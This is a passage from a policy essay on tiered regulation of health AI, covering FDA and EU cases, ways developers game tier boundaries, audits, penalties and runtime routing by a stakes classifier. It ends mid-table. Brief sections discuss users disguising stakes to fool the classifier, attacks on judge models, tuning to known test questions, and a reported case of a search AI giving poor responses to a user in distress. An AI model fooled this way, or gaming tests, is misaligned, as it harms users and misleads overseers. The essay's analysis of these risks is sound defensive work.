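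FDA formally ended the case with its *Closeout Letter* (2026), dated June 17. Citing the new guidance and WHOOP's changes to the product and its labelling, the agency said it didn't intend to enforce device requirements against the feature "as modified". This decision doesn't cover other products or later changes to the feature. The letter doesn't list WHOOP's changes, but the company told MedTech Dive that it had adjusted the boundaries on the dial so that nobody would think the feature was classifying blood pressure clinically. A spokesperson called the changes "purely visual", according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA drops blood pressure device enforcement against Whoop*.

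| FDA's objection in July 2025 | Position by June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Measuring blood pressure is diagnostic in itself | Abandoned for products that meet the wellness conditions |
| WHOOP claimed "medical-grade" insights | Such claims still disqualify a product, and WHOOP had removed this one |
| The coloured gauge suggests a diagnosis | The guidance bars most diagnostic thresholds but doesn't address colours, and WHOOP moved the boundaries |
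| A false reading could delay treatment | Clinical-looking values need validation, but the manufacturer can do it |

The change of policy settled the case, and WHOOP's modifications made its product fit the new policy. Changing the dial alone probably wouldn't have satisfied the FDA, which had objected to measuring blood pressure at all. No court ruled on the legal arguments, and the FDA never found that the feature wasn't a device. Honigman's *FDA's Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* explains that the agency doesn't examine whether products under the wellness policy are devices, and that being covered by the policy doesn't show that a product is safe or effective. Neither letter gives figures on the readings' accuracy, although the FDA's most serious objection was that wrong readings could kill people.

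Political support may have helped WHOOP. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, had told Congress in June 2025 that he wanted all Americans to use wearables, and Karow reports that the company lobbied him. That doesn't prove the lobbying changed the guidance, but a company with less access could reasonably wonder whether it would have got the same result. Owlet, which made a sock that tracked babies' oxygen levels and pulse, received a similar warning letter in 2021 and later got its products authorised.

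These disputes matter so much partly because a product is either a device or outside device law. The head of Oura, which makes a health-tracking ring, has asked Congress to create a category for products that warn but don't diagnose, according to JD Supra's *FDA Loosens the Reins on Wearable Tech*. An AI scheme that gives every function a tier would avoid some of this all-or-nothing problem, because even the lowest tier would have some requirements. Wellness chatbots have no such middle category yet. Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* describes the rules for them as unclear, and the 2026 update mainly clarified the rules for wearables.

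### Software that gives one recommendation

The FDA also issued new guidance on clinical decision support software on January 6, and replaced it with another version on January 29. By law, such software isn't a device if it meets four criteria: it doesn't analyse medical images or signals, it works from medical information, it supports a health professional's decisions, and it lets that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations.

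Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software that gave a clinician a single answer instead of a list of options failed the third test. Covington explains that developers seemed to need a list even when only one option was clinically appropriate. Under the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), such software still fails the test, but the agency won't enforce device requirements if only one option is appropriate and the software passes the other three tests. The new guidance illustrates this line with pairs of examples.

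| FDA doesn't intend to enforce | FDA still regulates |
|---|---|
| Predicting a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events | Predicting an event in the next 24 hours |
| Recommending a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommending one for acute back pain after an injury |
| Recommending an antibiotic from symptoms and medical history | Doing so while also analysing spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |

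The first two pairs differ in how much time the clinician has to check the recommendation, a factor that the rating procedure for AI functions also included. FDA staff said at the town hall that a prediction about the next 24 hours doesn't always fail the time test, so the limit isn't a fixed number of hours.

The new policy changes little for public chatbots. Software that makes recommendations to patients or carers is still a device, although other FDA policies spare some of it from enforcement. One of the agency's examples is a calculator that tells diabetic patients how much insulin to take with a meal. Covington points out that the FDA announced nothing new for symptom checkers or health chatbots. A language model for clinicians can qualify as a non-device if they can review the basis for its recommendations. But FDA staff had no specific recommendations when asked what usability tests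 would show this.

The agency issued both January guidances without first seeking public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger call unusual for changes that were more than minor. People can still send comments, but Covington warns that the FDA may not act on them until it next revises the guidance. Consultation might have exposed some gaps. For instance, the FDA doesn't define "clinically appropriate" or specify how far ahead a risk prediction must extend to be exempt from regulation. The 2022 version was also unpopular, and McCarty (2026), in *FDA reissues controversial CDS final guidance*, says it set a record for pushback.

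A promise not to enforce a rule is also easy to withdraw. The FDA could end its leniency towards single recommendations by issuing new guidance. Congress gave more protection to software that passes all four tests. The health secretary can bring such software back under device law only after finding that it is reasonably likely to have serious health consequences, giving notice, and allowing a period for comment.

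### How Europe handles the same disputes

In the best-known European ruling on whether software is a medical device, the companies wanted device status. France required a national certificate for software that helps doctors prescribe drugs. Philips and Snitem, a French trade association for medical technology, argued that such software was already a medical device with a CE mark, so France couldn't demand a second approval.

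In December 2017, in *Snitem and Philips France*, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that software is a medical device if its maker intends it to use a patient's own data to detect contraindications, drug interactions or excessive doses, even if it doesn't act on the body. The court considered each function separately, so a module that only stores records isn't a device even if it belongs to the same product. This supports rating an assistant's functions one at a time. But because the ruling depends on the maker's intended purpose, it doesn't settle the status of a general assistant whose developer disclaims medical use.

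Rule 11 of the EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation sets the class of software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment. It depends on what harm those decisions may cause:

| Possible harm | Class |
|---|---|
| Death or irreversible deterioration of health | III |
| Serious deterioration of health, or surgery | IIb |
| Anything less | IIa |

Software for monitoring the body is in Class IIa or IIb, and all other medical software is in Class I. The official EU guidance leaves little in Class I, because it puts even software that informs care for a non-serious condition in Class IIa. An assistant sold to advise patients on chest pain would probably be in Class III. The words "may cause" are very open to argument, since almost any medical decision could kill someone in unusual circumstances.

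If a manufacturer and its notified body disagree about a device's class, the national authority in the manufacturer's country decides. A member state can also ask the European Commission to decide, for the whole EU, a product's class or whether it is a device at all. The authority that decides neither sells the product nor earns fees from the manufacturer for assessing it.

The Commission's plan to simplify device law, published in December 2025, would change Rule 11. The European Parliament and the national governments must agree to the change, and the 2017 rule applies until they adopt it. By contrast, the FDA reversed its position on blood pressure less than six months after the warning letter. The European route is much slower, but companies and patients can see a change coming and argue about it.

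### The argument over the two axes

The FDA hasn't adopted its two-axis grid, but people are already disputing how the agency would place products on it. In its October 2026 comments, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce says the axes give manufacturers and reviewers no consistent way to place a product. It accepts the FDA's point that a disclaimer doesn't make an answer less directive, but it wants the agency to explain what makes an answer directive. It asks for objective criteria and worked examples from different areas of medicine. Without them, it says, companies may rate similar products differently.

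This complaint seems fair. Suppose an assistant tells someone, "Most people with these symptoms see a doctor within a day." The sentence isn't an instruction, but many readers would take it as one, and the FDA's description of the axis doesn't make clear where the sentence belongs.

The Chamber also wants the FDA to decide whether a function is a device before rating its risk. It argues that the grid should help determine how much evidence a manufacturer needs, and that existing law should still determine the class and the route to market. If the grid also determined the class, the FDA would in effect have created a new classification system through a discussion paper.

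The most important disagreement is about tools for patients. According to Applied Clinical Trials, the FDA may want stricter controls for these tools, but the Chamber objects to treating a tool as riskier simply because its user is a patient. It contrasts software that gathers information for a patient's next appointment with software that recommends an immediate change of medication. The Chamber believes the rating should depend on how an output leads to action, including how urgent the situation is and whether a qualified person reviews the output first.

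The two approaches would usually give the same answer. The Chamber's own test would give chest pain advice a high rating, because it is urgent and nobody reviews it first. With the appointment tool, a doctor sees the information before anyone changes the treatment. A reasonable compromise would start patient-facing functions at a higher rating and let the manufacturer lower it by showing that a qualified person will review the output before anyone acts on it.

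The AMA (American Medical Association), which represents doctors, was less specific. It called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation, which both the FDA and the Chamber could agree with. For patients, a strict default protects against errors they can't spot but may deprive them of a tool when they can't get an appointment. A rating based on severe injury could also miss the lesser harms that patient advocates want monitored.

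Some legal experts also question the FDA's power over devices that could perform a doctor's duties and warn of confusion among regulators, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. In the United States, the states license doctors and the FDA regulates products, but software that diagnoses and prescribes on its own resembles both a doctor and a product. If the courts shared these doubts, the FDA's authority could be weakest over the most autonomous functions, which its own framework treats as the riskiest.

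### A dispute procedure for AI tiers

A scheme for AI can prevent some disputes by publishing examples. The FDA's decision support guidance has a good format for this, because each pair starts with one function and changes a single detail that moves it across the line. A similar list for AI tiers might include:

| Lower tier | Upper tier |
|---|---|
| Explaining what long-acting insulin does | Advising a user whether to take two more units tonight |
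| Suggesting a cream for a poison ivy rash | Advising someone with a rash who is also struggling to breathe |
| Explaining how eviction appeals work | Telling a tenant the deadline for their own appeal |

Whoever runs the scheme should add an example after each important dispute, so that the next developer doesn't have to argue the same point.

While a dispute is open, a new function should stay in the upper tier. Suppose a function receives 10,000 questions a day and the final decision puts it in the upper tier. As before, assume that 1% of its failures cause serious harm and that the assistant fails as often as its tier allows. The longer period below is the time between WHOOP's warning letter and the closeout letter.

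| Length of dispute | Serious harms at the lower-tier limit (1 in 360) | Serious harms at the upper-tier limit (1 in 3,650) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 17 | 1.6 |
| 338 days | 94 | 9 |

If the function turns out to belong in the lower tier, the strict default will have delayed its release or caused some unnecessary refusals. A short deadline for settling the dispute limits this harm.

Existing functions need a different default. A function already in the lower tier should stay there during a dispute unless the complaint includes credible evidence of death or lasting harm. In that case it should move up at once, and the developer can argue for moving it back. If any complaint were enough to move a function up, a competitor could disrupt a product just by filing one.

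Sixty days, the limit for a section 513(g) reply, would be a sensible deadline for most cases. If the regulator misses it, the case could go straight to the person who hears appeals, and the regulator could publish a count of its overdue cases. The developer shouldn't automatically get the lower tier, because an overworked regulator would then approve risky functions by default.

The regulator should publish its decision with the reasons, the evidence, the tier and any changes the developer had to make. It could do this without revealing trade secrets. The WHOOP closeout letter is a poor model because a rival can't learn from it which dial boundaries would be acceptable.

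An appeal should go to someone who took no part in the first decision. The same FDA official signed both letters to WHOOP, so we can't tell much from the outcome about how an independent reviewer would have seen the case, though neither decision was necessarily unfair. A developer that runs its own scheme could send appeals to outside experts who don't report to the product team. Users and clinicians should also be able to appeal, because a developer will rarely complain that its own function is in too low a tier.

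Sometimes a dispute will show that the rule is wrong. The regulator should then decide the case under the existing rule, publish a proposed change and invite comments before applying the change to everyone. If there is evidence of serious harm, the regulator could tighten a rule immediately and consult afterwards. Loosening a rule can usually wait a few months for comments, and the people who would bear the added risk should have a chance to object.

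## Gaming the boundaries between tiers

A developer that dislikes a tier can dispute it openly, as WHOOP did. It can also describe or build a function to fall just below the boundary, so that nobody questions its classification.

Suppose a company is building a function that tells people what to do after they miss a dose of a prescribed medicine. It is close to the line between the two tiers, because a late dose of many medicines does little harm but a wrong answer about a few can be dangerous. The numbers of test questions below come from the earlier limits, and the costs are invented.

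| | Lower tier | Upper tier |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | 1,080 | 10,950 |
| Cost of testing at $40 a question | $43,200 | $438,000 |
| Clinical confirmation | $50,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Total | $93,200 | $1,438,000 |

The company can pay for the upper tier, or it can spend $600,000 on a redesign so that the function answers only for a list of low-risk medicines and connects everyone else to a pharmacist. The redesign lowers the stakes, and with lower-tier testing it costs about $693,000. The company could also spend $20,000 to change "Take it now" to "many people take it when they remember" and add a disclaimer. Users would get the same advice as before, but if the raters accept the new wording, the total would be about $113,000.

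The scheme should encourage the redesign, but rewording the function costs $580,000 less. The reworded function would then only have to meet the lower tier's limit, which allows about ten times as many serious harms.

In its October 2026 comments, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned the FDA that a grid could create "sharp discontinuities", where a small difference in how someone characterises a device greatly changes the requirements. Manufacturers might then design around the boundaries instead of the actual risk. The argument is sound even though the Chamber's members include device manufacturers, which would benefit from more gradual changes in requirements.

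Users may also disguise the stakes of a request, which is a problem for the software that detects tiers in a running system.

### What French firms do at 50 employees

AI tiers are too new for anyone to have measured how developers respond to them, but economists have studied a similar boundary in French labour law. Many rules start to apply when a firm has 50 employees. It must then set up a works council and a health and safety committee, and send the labour ministry detailed information about its staff.

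Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, analysed data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007. The number of firms normally falls smoothly as size increases, following a pattern called a power law. France has more firms than this pattern predicts just below 50 employees and fewer just above. Among larger firms, the smooth pattern resumes at a lower level. The United States has no similar excess of firms just below 50 employees.

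The researchers used the bulge, the valley and the drop to estimate that the rules cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. In their model, a firm stays at 49 employees if the profit it gives up by staying small is less than the cost of complying. In one of their illustrations, a labour tax of just 1% and a fixed cost of 7% of one worker's wage are enough to leave no firms with 50 to 59 employees.

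"Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution" estimates that French labour rules that start at 50 employees cost 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. Those figures don't carry over to AI, because they depend on French wages and on effects across the whole economy. How firms behave near the threshold is more relevant. A firm that would otherwise have 500 employees doesn't shrink to 49 to avoid the rules. Similarly, a developer can't easily pass off chest pain advice as low-risk, so the pressure to misclassify falls on borderline functions, such as advice about missed doses.

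A firm that stays at 49 employees has to limit its size, and the results held up when the researchers allowed for ways of evading the rules. An AI developer can more easily change a function's description without changing the function. But a regulator can reject a description that is misleading, whereas it can't object to a firm that really has 49 employees.

### Disclaimers

The easiest way to make an answer look less risky is to add a disclaimer. Innolitics reports that, in the FDA's view, adding "talk to your doctor" does not make an output that directs action less directive, while Hall Render says only that it "may not".

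Raters can handle most disclaimers by ignoring them and rating the rest of the response. If an assistant tells someone to take two more units of insulin tonight and then suggests talking to a doctor, it has still given a dose, and the doctor may not be available until morning.

A developer that thinks its warning works can test it by showing half the participants in a study the answer with the warning and half the answer without it, then asking whether they would act on it. If 60% would act on the answer without the warning and 58% with it, the warning has almost no effect. If only 20% would act on it with the warning, people rely on the answer much less, and the rating should reflect that. The test costs money, but the developer who wants the lower rating can pay for it.

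Companies also put disclaimers in their terms of service. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider can't avoid the AI Act's high-risk category just by excluding high-risk uses in its terms if its examples or marketing promote them.

### Narrow claims and broad use

Some companies claim only modest uses for a product that people also use for more serious ones. A developer might market a chatbot as a source of "general wellness information" while knowing that many customers ask it whether they need an ambulance.

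Under the draft guidelines, if a provider presents a general-purpose system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. But a provider that states clear limits in all its materials could apparently keep its system out of the high-risk category even if many customers ignored those limits, because the Act treats use outside the intended purpose as misuse.

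The Digital Omnibus creates another opening for gaming when AI is built into regulated products. Under the European Union's revised definition, whether a component has a safety function depends on the purpose its provider gives it, and features meant solely for convenience or user assistance don't count. A manufacturer therefore has a reason to call a borderline feature a convenience.

The mismatch shows up in conversation logs, but a developer can make it look trivial by reporting it as a percentage. In the earlier example, only 1% of questions belong in the higher tier, but that is 10,000 questions a day. A limit on unclaimed high-stakes use should therefore be set as a number of questions rather than a share of traffic.

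Rare high-stakes questions are hard to find in a large product. If 100 of a million daily questions are high-stakes, reviewers would have to read about 30,000 randomly chosen ones for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Software has to pick out likely cases first, and reviewers should also read a random sample of the rest to see what the software misses.

A developer that sincerely claims a narrow use for its product can build that limit into it. In 2024, Innolitics advised manufacturers to restrict inputs and outputs so that nobody could use a medical device as a general-purpose chatbot like ChatGPT.

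### Splitting a function into harmless parts

A developer could split advice on insulin doses into three modules and call them a diary, a chart and a calculator. The first summarises the user's blood sugar readings, the second estimates how far they are above target, and the third converts that difference into units of insulin, so the user still gets a dose.

Under the European Commission's draft, several AI systems count as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. The same rule would apply to linked agents. A module that would qualify for an exemption by itself loses it when it is part of such a system, but separable modules that don't feed into the decision can keep theirs.

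Honest developers split functions too, and rating a chest pain function separately from a rash function makes a scheme more accurate. Splitting becomes gaming when the separately rated parts work together. An assessor can trace where each module's output goes and rate the final result that reaches the user. This takes longer than reading a list of functions, and the developer has to disclose how the product works internally.

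The hardest case is when the parts belong to different companies. If one app estimates the difference and another turns it into a dose, neither company controls the result. The second app should still get the higher rating, because it gives the dose.

### A reviewer in name only

Adding a human reviewer can make a product safer, but a company can also appoint one who approves everything. A company could game the FDA's grid this way because the grid places supervised actions in a lower tier than autonomous ones.

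Under the Commission's draft, companies have less to gain from adding a human reviewer. Human involvement doesn't change whether a use is on the high-risk list, and a provider can't exempt a system simply by requiring someone to check it. The reviewer's role matters only as evidence that the AI does a minor task, such as preparing documents.

A reviewer who approves recommendations without really checking them usually leaves evidence. If one nurse approves 1,000 recommendations in an eight-hour shift, each gets less than 29 seconds on average. An approval rate of 99.9% is also suspicious, though it could mean the system rarely makes mistakes. The best check is to plant known errors among the recommendations, count how many the reviewer catches, and remove any missed errors before they reach a patient.

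The result can go straight into the formula for tolerable failures, here for the upper-tier example.

| Errors the reviewer catches | Chance that a failure causes serious harm | Tolerable failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 1 in 3,650 |
| 20% | 0.008 | 1 in 2,920 |
| 90% | 0.001 | 1 in 365 |

A reviewer who catches 90% of errors justifies a limit close to the lower tier's, while one who catches 20% justifies little change. Testing a reviewer with fifty planted errors gives only a rough estimate of the catch rate. If the reviewer catches 45, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 97%. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer catches dangerous errors as often as minor ones, so the planted errors should include many dangerous ones.

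### Tuning to a known test

If developers know the test questions, they can train a model to answer them without making it better at anything else. Innolitics reports that the FDA worries about this problem, called contamination, and about saturation, where most systems do so well on a test that it no longer separates good ones from bad.

Testers can detect this problem by using new questions. Suppose an assistant passes all 10,950 questions in a published test and then fails eight of 1,000 new ones on the same subjects. A system within the upper-tier limit would fail about 0.3 of the new questions on average, so eight failures are very unlikely to be bad luck. The new questions might be harder, which testers can check by giving both sets to an older model that has seen neither. If it does equally well on both, the sets are about equally difficult.

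The remedy is to keep some questions secret and replace them regularly. Clinicians have to write the replacements, and honest developers can't study all the questions they got wrong. The testers could publish retired questions so that developers can still learn from their mistakes.

### When providers exempt themselves

Under Article 6(3) of the AI Act, a provider can decide that its own system isn't high-risk even though the system's use is on the Annex III list of high-risk uses. The system has to meet only one of four conditions. The examples below follow the Commission's draft guidelines.

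| Condition | Could qualify | Would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| The system performs a narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Scoring or ranking the applications |
| It improves finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed report | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| It detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement | Finding inconsistencies in past benefit decisions | Proposing outcomes for current cases |
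| It does preparatory work | Giving an official the relevant law | Recommending how to decide the case |

The Commission wants providers to read these conditions narrowly, and the system must not materially influence the decision. But there is no separate test of whether the system is dangerous, so a provider that meets a condition can use the exemption even if some risk remains.

The Article 6(3) exemption is never available for profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as someone's work or health. A tool that ranks job applicants by predicted performance remains high-risk, and a tool that uses callers' personal data to judge how ill they are probably does too. Systems that are high-risk through product law can't use the exemption either, which rules out most medical devices.

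The company that would save money by using the exemption also decides whether it applies, although national authorities supervise the decision. To make these decisions visible, the Act requires providers to register exempted systems in an EU database. In November 2025 the Commission proposed removing this requirement as part of the Digital Omnibus. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the EU's data protection bodies advised against the removal because it would undermine accountability and public trust.

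A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm alert, reports that both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, restored the registration duty. The final law keeps the duty but removes two of the items that providers had to enter, and it describes registration as crucial for market surveillance and public accountability. Providers must also document their assessment before release, and national authorities can ask to see it.

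A register at least lets outsiders see which companies have exempted themselves and challenge the doubtful cases. Authorities would otherwise have to discover a system before they could ask for the assessment. They can reclassify a system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the high-risk rules.

Article 6(3) doesn't apply yet, so there is no record of how companies use it. The guidelines aren't binding. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version of them by the end of 2026.

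An AI tier scheme should copy the register and require slightly more information. Each entry could name the function, its tier and the main reason for the rating. This would add very little work for developers, because they have to write down their reasons anyway.

### Smaller steps between requirements

The Chamber's preferred remedy is to let requirements rise in proportion to risk, so that a small change in a rating brings only a small saving. The formulas for failure rates and test sizes already allow this. A test with no failures needs about 3/p questions, and p = H / (N × s), so:

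test questions ≈ 3 × N × s / H

With 10,000 questions a day and a tolerance of ten serious harms a year, as before, this gives:

| Chance that a failure causes serious harm (s) | Test questions |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,095 |
| 0.002 | 2,190 |
| 0.005 | 5,475 |
| 0.01 | 10,950 |

A developer that lowers its estimate of s by 10% avoids 10% of the questions, whereas one that drops below a tier boundary avoids about 90%.

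But nobody can measure s as precisely as a sliding scale requires. An honest estimate can be wrong by a factor of ten, and every developer has a reason to lower its estimate, not just those near a boundary. Some requirements also can't rise smoothly with s. For example, a company either runs a study with patients or doesn't. And an honest company can no longer look up its requirements by tier.

Evidence from Portugal suggests that more boundaries may hide the problem without solving it. Portuguese labour law has several size thresholds, and Garicano and colleagues note that firms don't cluster clearly at any one of them. Yet the Portuguese study they cite estimated substantial effects on productivity.

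A mixed design seems best, with a few tiers to decide whether a function needs a patient study and the sliding scale to set the number of test questions. Avoiding the patient study would still bring the largest saving, so assessors could concentrate on functions rated just below that boundary.

The FDA hasn't yet had to decide what each region of its grid would require. Until it does, companies will find it hard to design products to avoid a stricter tier, but honest companies will also find it hard to budget for a product.

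### Judging by observed use

A regulator could base the tier on what people do with a product instead of what its maker says about it. This is probably the most useful of the remedies, because it makes disclaimers, narrow claims and artificial splits less effective.

The main drawback of setting tiers by actual use is uncertainty. A company could design a recipe assistant in good faith and find, six months later, that thousands of people with kidney disease are using it to plan their diets. If that function moves to a higher tier immediately, the company must withdraw it or pay for tests it never planned. Investors may avoid products whose requirements depend on how people use them.

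The regulator could give the developer a 60-day grace period to block the unplanned use or start meeting the upper tier's requirements, unless someone has already been seriously hurt. A developer could also get a provisional decision on its tier before launch by running a small trial and submitting the logs.

Reviewing conversations also puts privacy at risk, because the most important ones often contain medical details. Developers can remove names and let outside reviewers read samples on the company's own systems. They should also be required to keep enough records to show how people use the product, because otherwise the easiest way to avoid a higher tier is not to collect that information.

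### Random audits

A regulator can't examine every function closely, but it can examine some at random. Suppose a developer has 200 functions in the lower tier and auditors pick ten a year. Each function has a 5% chance of being audited that year. If the developer has disguised 20 of them, there is about a 66% chance that the auditors will pick at least one of the 20. Random audits are therefore much more likely to catch a developer that disguises many functions than one that disguises a single function.

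Auditors could improve the odds by borrowing the French method. If raters give each function a numerical score, the regulator can plot the scores and look for a bulge just below the boundary. A bulge would show auditors where to look more often. It wouldn't prove that any particular developer had cheated, because it would also include companies that made their functions safer to qualify for the lower tier, which the scheme is meant to encourage.

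Audits also burden honest companies, which have to produce records and answer questions just as often as dishonest ones. Few auditors know enough about both medicine and AI. Audits in the lower tier should therefore be short, with a full investigation only if the first look finds a problem.

### Penalties for under-classification

An audit deters gaming only if being caught costs more than the company expected to save. The penalty has to exceed:

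saving / chance of being caught

The company with the missed-dose function saves $580,000 by rewording instead of redesigning. If no redesign is possible, it saves about $1.32 million by avoiding the upper tier.

| Chance of being caught | Penalty needed if a redesign is possible | Penalty needed if it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $11.6 million | $26.5 million |
| 25% | $2.3 million | $5.3 million |
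| 50% | $1.2 million | $2.6 million |

More frequent audits allow smaller penalties, which matters because a small company may go bankrupt before it pays $26 million. In Rogers's study, bankruptcy similarly weakened the threat of lawsuits against small device makers.

Large penalties also frighten honest developers. Ana and Ben, the two careful raters in the earlier example, disagreed about three of the six functions. If regulators fined developers for every rating they later overturned, developers would put almost everything in the upper tier or drop useful functions. The scheme would then drift back towards a single strict standard.

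Penalties should therefore depend on what the developer knew and disclosed. Supplying misleading information is already a separate offence under EU law. The EU's AI Office will generally supervise assistants whose developer also made the underlying model. It can fine a company for giving it incorrect or incomplete answers, and can charge up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day the company refuses an inspection.

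A developer that rated a function too low, but disclosed the relevant facts and gave honest reasons, should have to move it to a higher tier but shouldn't be fined. One that hid usage logs or invented a reviewer should be fined at least as much as it saved through the lower rating. Regulators will sometimes find it hard to tell the two apart, and a well-advised company can prepare plausible reasons in advance. Requiring those reasons before launch at least prevents a company from making them up after someone has been hurt.

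## Enforcing the tiers in a running system

Ratings, tests and audits apply to functions described in advance. Users don't say which function they want, so a running assistant needs software that infers the function from the conversation and applies the right tier before the user reads the answer.

### The parts of the system

The table follows a person who starts by asking what long-acting insulin does and ends by asking whether to take two more units tonight.

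| Part | What it does | In the insulin conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes classifier | Estimates the chance that the conversation has reached an upper-tier function | The estimate jumps when the user mentions their own dose |
| Tier rule | Raises the tier easily and lowers it slowly | The upper tier still applies after a question about breakfast |
| Routing | Sends the conversation to the model and instructions that passed that tier's tests | The dosing function takes over from general education |
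| Checks | Examine the draft answer before the user sees it | A second model works out the dose separately |
| Abstention or a person | Deals with answers that fail the checks | The assistant gives safe advice for tonight and offers a call with a nurse |
| Log | Records what each part did | An auditor can find the message at which the tier changed |

The classifier has to read the whole conversation because a request for a dose may be as short as "So is two OK?" It should also read the draft answer, since a general question about insulin can produce a reply that contains a dose, which raises the stakes.

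Tests of Google's search engine illustrate how much context can matter. For *Google Search*, Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested two AI features on accounts set up for children. AI Overview writes a fresh summary for each search, while AI Mode holds a conversation. A tester searched for extreme weight loss tips and then asked about a red mark on their knuckle. AI Overview suggested eczema and contact dermatitis. AI Mode connected the mark to the earlier searches, recognised it as a sign of habitual vomiting and urged emergency care. The two features may also use different models, so context probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

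One alarming message should be enough to raise the tier, but a few harmless ones shouldn't lower it. Someone with chest pain may ask where to park at the hospital, and then whether to take an aspirin while they wait. The tier should come down only when something has resolved the earlier concern. For example, running the whole conversation through a slower, more accurate classifier might show that the user is writing a school essay about heart attacks.

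OpenAI used a less cautious rule when it began testing safety routing in ChatGPT in September 2025. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying that the system switched models message by message and only temporarily. This keeps the interruption short but could send the question about aspirin back to the ordinary model.

Lowering the tier slowly makes each false alarm last longer. If every harmless message has an independent 1% chance of raising the tier by mistake, a conversation of 20 such messages has an 18% chance of reaching the upper tier. A developer who measures false alarms only per message will underestimate how many users are inconvenienced.

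A new chat starts without the context of earlier ones unless something carries it over. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a partial solution called safety summaries. A model writes short factual notes about earlier warning signs. ChatGPT keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. They currently cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. A similar note could carry last night's blood sugar reading into this morning's chat, though some users won't want an assistant to keep medical details they thought were gone.

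Other users will try to lower the tier themselves. A person who finds that "chest pain" brings up a long list of screening questions may write "sore muscles" next time, and someone who wants a dangerous dose may claim to be a nurse. A sensible rule lets unverified statements raise the tier but not lower it. A hospital login could lower it, because the hospital has confirmed who the user is. The testers who attack the model should also try to fool the classifier.

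### Checking the answer before the user sees it

Once a query is routed to the upper tier, the system can use more computation to answer it, most simply by using a stronger model or giving the model longer to reason. OpenAI chose this method with safety in mind, and reports in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that in its tests, reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently and resist hostile prompts better. This is evidence that extra computation can improve robustness, but it comes from the models' maker and compares models that also had different training. It doesn't show how much a single model's failures would fall if it reasoned for longer.

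Another check is to ask the model the same question several times and accept the answer only if most attempts agree. This works well on random errors. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of being wrong in the same way, a majority of five is wrong only about 0.9% of the time. But it doesn't catch errors that the model makes every time. If half of the 10% comes from questions the model always gets wrong, the vote reduces the error rate only to about 5%. Assistant B, which mishandled its two heart attack questions in all ten phrasings, would have passed an agreement check.

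Using different models helps because they are less likely to share the same gaps. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, found that attacks succeeded 73.8% of the time against a small model acting as a judge, and still succeeded 19.3% of the time against a committee of seven different models. The operator of a health assistant would have to pay for seven models to get this protection.

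The upper tier could also require sources. Ye and colleagues report that medical models often cite papers that are only loosely relevant or don't fully support the claim, and that good search results don't guarantee a correct answer. A link alone is therefore weak evidence, so the software has to compare each important claim with the passage it cites and check that the passage is current and applies to the patient. For example, a correct source on adult doses doesn't help a user who is asking about a child.

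The system should block any answer that fails these checks, and it can also stop answers that fall below the tier's confidence threshold. How much the threshold helps depends on whether the model's wrong answers tend to have low confidence scores. Suppose a model fails on 1 in 730 upper-tier questions, five times the limit, and the developer sends the least confident 5%, or 500 questions a day, to clinicians who make no mistakes. If those 500 contain 80% of the failures, the system just meets its limit. If they contain 40%, the clinicians spend most of their day on answers that were fine, and the system still fails at three times the limit.

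Ye and colleagues warn that two measurements used in this kind of selective answering have limits. A common measure of calibration can change with how researchers group the confidence scores, and summaries of the trade-off between making fewer errors and answering more questions are hard to compare across tasks. A developer should therefore measure the trade-off separately for questions about insulin doses and chest pain, rather than copy a threshold from one to the other.

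A system that declines to answer also needs something better to offer. Common Sense Media found that when a tester told AI Mode they felt like a burden to their family, it returned only a list of links, two of them to forums where users discuss suicidal thoughts. Both Google features also sometimes recommended an eating disorder helpline that has been disconnected since 2023. These fallbacks are part of the function, so the developer should test them as thoroughly as the answers. It should write emergency messages in advance, check the telephone numbers regularly and find out whether anyone answers them at night.

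### Why missed questions dominate

A perfect set of checks does no good for a question that never reaches them. To see how much this matters, let r be the share of upper-tier questions that the classifier catches. Let p(high) be the failure rate on the questions it catches, and p(low) the failure rate on upper-tier questions that it leaves in the lower tier by mistake. The failure rate that users experience is:

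real failure rate = r × p(high) + (1 − r) × p(low)

In the running example, p(high) is 0.00027, the upper tier's limit. A reasonable guess for p(low) is 0.02. This is worse than the lower tier's own limit of 1 in 360, because that limit applies to rashes and other minor questions, and nobody has tested the lower-tier setup on heart attacks. With a classifier that catches 95%:

0.95 × 0.00027 + 0.05 × 0.02 ≈ 0.00126

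The classifier misses 500 of the 10,000 upper-tier questions each day, and about ten of those get an unacceptable answer. The other 9,500 produce fewer than three, so the missed 5% account for nearly 80% of the failures. The overall failure rate is more than four times the target, even though the upper tier met the target on the questions that reached it.

A developer could try to compensate by making the upper tier better than it has to be, but this soon stops helping. The table shows the number of serious harms per year, against a limit of ten, using the earlier assumption that 1% of failures lead to a serious harm.

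| Share of upper-tier questions caught | Harms if p(high) just meets the limit | Harms if p(high) is half the limit |
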